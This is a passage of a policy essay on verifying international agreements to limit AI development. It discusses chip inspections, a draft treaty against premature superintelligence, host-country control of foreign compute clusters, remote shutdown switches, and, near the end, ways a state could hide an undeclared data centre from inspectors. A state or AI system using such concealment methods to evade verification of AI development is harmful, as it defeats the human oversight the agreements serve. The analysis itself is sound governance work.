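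Inspectors could start with simple methods. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none are removed. It also describes a technical limit that might suit a host whose cluster mainly serves users. Chips would be split into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections within each group but very slow ones to the outside. Each group could still answer users' questions, but could not efficiently join thousands of other chips in a training run.

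The most demanding proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), is a complete draft treaty. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop anyone from building AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers such AI a threat to human survival, and they acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for such a treaty. The table shows what some of the treaty's terms would mean for the cluster in H.

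| Duty | What the draft requires | Effect in H |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration | Register clusters above 16 H100-equivalents within 120 days and update the register every 90 days | The site is 6,250 times the threshold |
| Transfers | Give 14 days' notice and get approval before moving AI chips | The company from A needs approval to bring in replacements |
| Training | No runs above 10²⁴ operations; approval needed above 10²² | B's developer needs written consent from American and Chinese inspectors |
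| Inspection | Continuous checks at declared sites; access to suspected sites within 24 hours | H has to admit foreign officials |
| Reporting | Report and halt any run found above the limits | H may have to act against both the company from A and the developer from B |
| Location | Put chips in fewer places on request | H might have to merge smaller sites |

H would have to be a member to keep a cluster, because the draft would let only members own or operate this kind of AI hardware. It would normally forbid sales of AI chips to non-members. Once secure technology for remote shutdown existed, the coalition's executive council could also switch off chips if it could not verify how their owner was using them.

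The threshold for declaring a cluster is about 47 times lower than the one in the American rule on remote access, because even a few hundred chips can do a lot of training if they run uninterrupted. Under the draft's efficiency assumptions, the whole cluster in H could perform 10²⁴ operations in less than three hours. Inspectors who had to wait 24 hours for access would arrive long after such a run had finished, so continuous checks would matter far more than the right to demand entry.

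Declaration also carries a risk for H. The coalition would pass everything it received to both the United States and China, so if A were the United States, H would be telling China where an American cluster was and what chips it held. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that an enemy could use such lists to choose targets, but note that the same danger did not stop the United States and the Soviet Union from telling each other where their nuclear weapons bases were. This may not reassure a small country without nuclear weapons, especially after Iranian drones hit data centres in the Gulf.

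### Why fewer foreign clusters would be easier to check

An agreement is simpler to run if fewer governments have to cooperate. Scher and Thiergart argue that concentrating compute, such as through export controls, reduces the number of governments whose participation is crucial. Caps on foreign presence could have the same effect. If American companies kept nearly all their chips in the United States, inspectors would have fewer countries to visit and fewer chips in transit to track.

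Responsibility would also be clearer. Suppose B's developer trains a model above the limit on the cluster in H. H can say it had no access to the machines, A can say the cluster was outside its territory, and B can say it did not know what its company was doing abroad. If the developer had used its own cluster at home, B's government could not blame another state.

Scher and colleagues try to solve this by making all three governments responsible. Their draft forbids members to host, fund or assist banned research. They give the example of a company in one country whose employee in a second country runs chips in a third. Each state would have to stop the part that took place under its authority. That closes a gap in the law, but an investigator would still have to establish what each government knew.

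Reporting duties could mislead that investigator. Under the test Baker and colleagues suggest, H's silence might count as a sign of complicity, but H could know as little as Malaysia's trade ministry did about the customers in Johor. A fairer rule would judge H by what it could observe, such as electricity use, and require the company from A to report large training runs to H and the international inspectors at the same time. If the company hid a run from both, H would have a good defence.

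Moving clusters back to their home state makes them easier for that state to count, but not necessarily for its rivals. Under the draft agreement, inspectors could enter a suspected site only if the executive council agreed unanimously. The council would at first consist of the United States and China, so each could veto an inspection of a suspected site on its own territory. Declared clusters would still have inspectors, and both countries could still use spies and satellites, but neither would have independent authority inside the other's data centres.

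### A foreign cluster as a hostage

A cluster in a third country is easier for outsiders to reach. If H suspected the company from A of breaking the agreement, it could send in its own inspectors under its own law, without waiting for the council. It could also cut the power, since stopping the cluster would be enough in this case.

At least one published proposal considers using this power deliberately. In their notes on withdrawal, Scher and colleagues mention that countries could move key AI infrastructure to third countries, where it could be "confiscated or destroyed if a party withdrew from the agreement". They give the idea one sentence and leave it out of the draft, which uses what they call minimal deterrence. They do not discuss which countries would hold the clusters, who would decide that a state had broken the agreement, or what the hosts would gain.

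Thomas Schelling observed in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that enemies without a court to enforce their bargains used to exchange hostages, and Oliver Williamson later applied the idea to companies. Neither wrote about AI compute, so the arrangement described here is an inference from their work. American and Chinese companies would each place a large cluster in H, and H would shut down either one if its home state broke the agreement. Both states would have to take part, because an American cluster alone would secure only the American promise.

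Agreeing to host-country control would also signal that a state intends to keep its promise. Suppose a company from state A has $4 billion of equipment in host state H. If A intends to keep its promise, it would lose the cluster only through a mistake or an abuse. If the probability of that is, say, 5 percent, the expected loss is $0.2 billion. If A intends to cheat and has a 60 percent chance of losing the cluster, the expected loss is $2.4 billion. A's willingness to put the cluster in H is therefore evidence of its intentions if the other side's trust is worth between $0.2 billion and $2.4 billion to A.

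On the same figures, this hostage is too small to deter serious cheating. A government would not stop pursuing superintelligence just to save $2.4 billion if it thought superintelligence would bring it lasting military superiority. The cluster in H is also such a small share of the world's AI compute that losing it would barely affect the United States. Effective deterrence would require both powers to put a large part of their compute abroad, which would expose more of their models to theft and leave them with less compute to use in a crisis.

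Controlling the chips would also not give the host control of a model that the violation had already produced, because the developer could already have copied the weights to its home country.

### How the arrangement could fail

H might side with the operator, for example by warning it before an inspection or accepting a poor excuse. Closing the site for good would cost H the same $4.5 billion in future benefits as driving the company away. That potential loss makes H's promise to the operator believable, but it also makes H's threat to shut the cluster down hard to believe. The other members could compensate H for the lost income, but they would have to agree on the payment before any violation, when each would prefer that someone else paid.

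H could also seize the cluster without cause, because it wants the chips or because a rival of A has offered it something in return. The draft agreement allows a member to seize a cluster on "credible evidence" of a violation. The member must explain its purpose publicly and stop once the threat has ended, and the executive council reviews the action. But the review may come after the seizure, and if the council had to be unanimous, the United States or China could block a ruling against a host that had acted on its behalf.

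Collusion makes the signal less informative by reducing what a cheating state expects to lose, and wrongful seizure does so by increasing what an honest state expects to lose. If both kinds of state had a 20 percent chance of losing the cluster, both would expect to lose $0.8 billion, and other states could learn nothing about A's intentions from its decision to build in H.

Switches that each side could operate remotely would reduce the need for a trustworthy host. Scher and colleagues suggest that American and Chinese officials could install them in each other's clusters, or require chips to get regular approval from several governments to keep working. A rival with its own switch would not depend on H to act, but it could use the switch without cause. The technology is also not ready. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop chip controls that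 could withstand a capable state, and Baker and colleagues warn that millions of insecure chips already in use might have to be replaced.

None of these arrangements covers an undeclared cluster. A state could leave 100,000 chips in H as proof of good faith and train the forbidden model at home. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find sites with about 10,000 H100-equivalents, but are unsure about sites with 1,000. Under their efficiency assumptions, 1,000 H100s could reach the draft's training limit in about 12 days. Wasil and colleagues list ways to hide a data centre, such as placing it inside a power plant, where its electricity use would not stand out, or pumping its heat into a large body of water.

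Finding such a site would depend less on H than on people and records in the cheating state. Baker and colleagues place more trust in whistleblowers and in following chips from the factory to their destruction than in searching for suspicious buildings. If someone found a hidden cluster, H could still shut down the declared one, but that threat would deter a state only to the extent that it expected someone to find the hidden chips.
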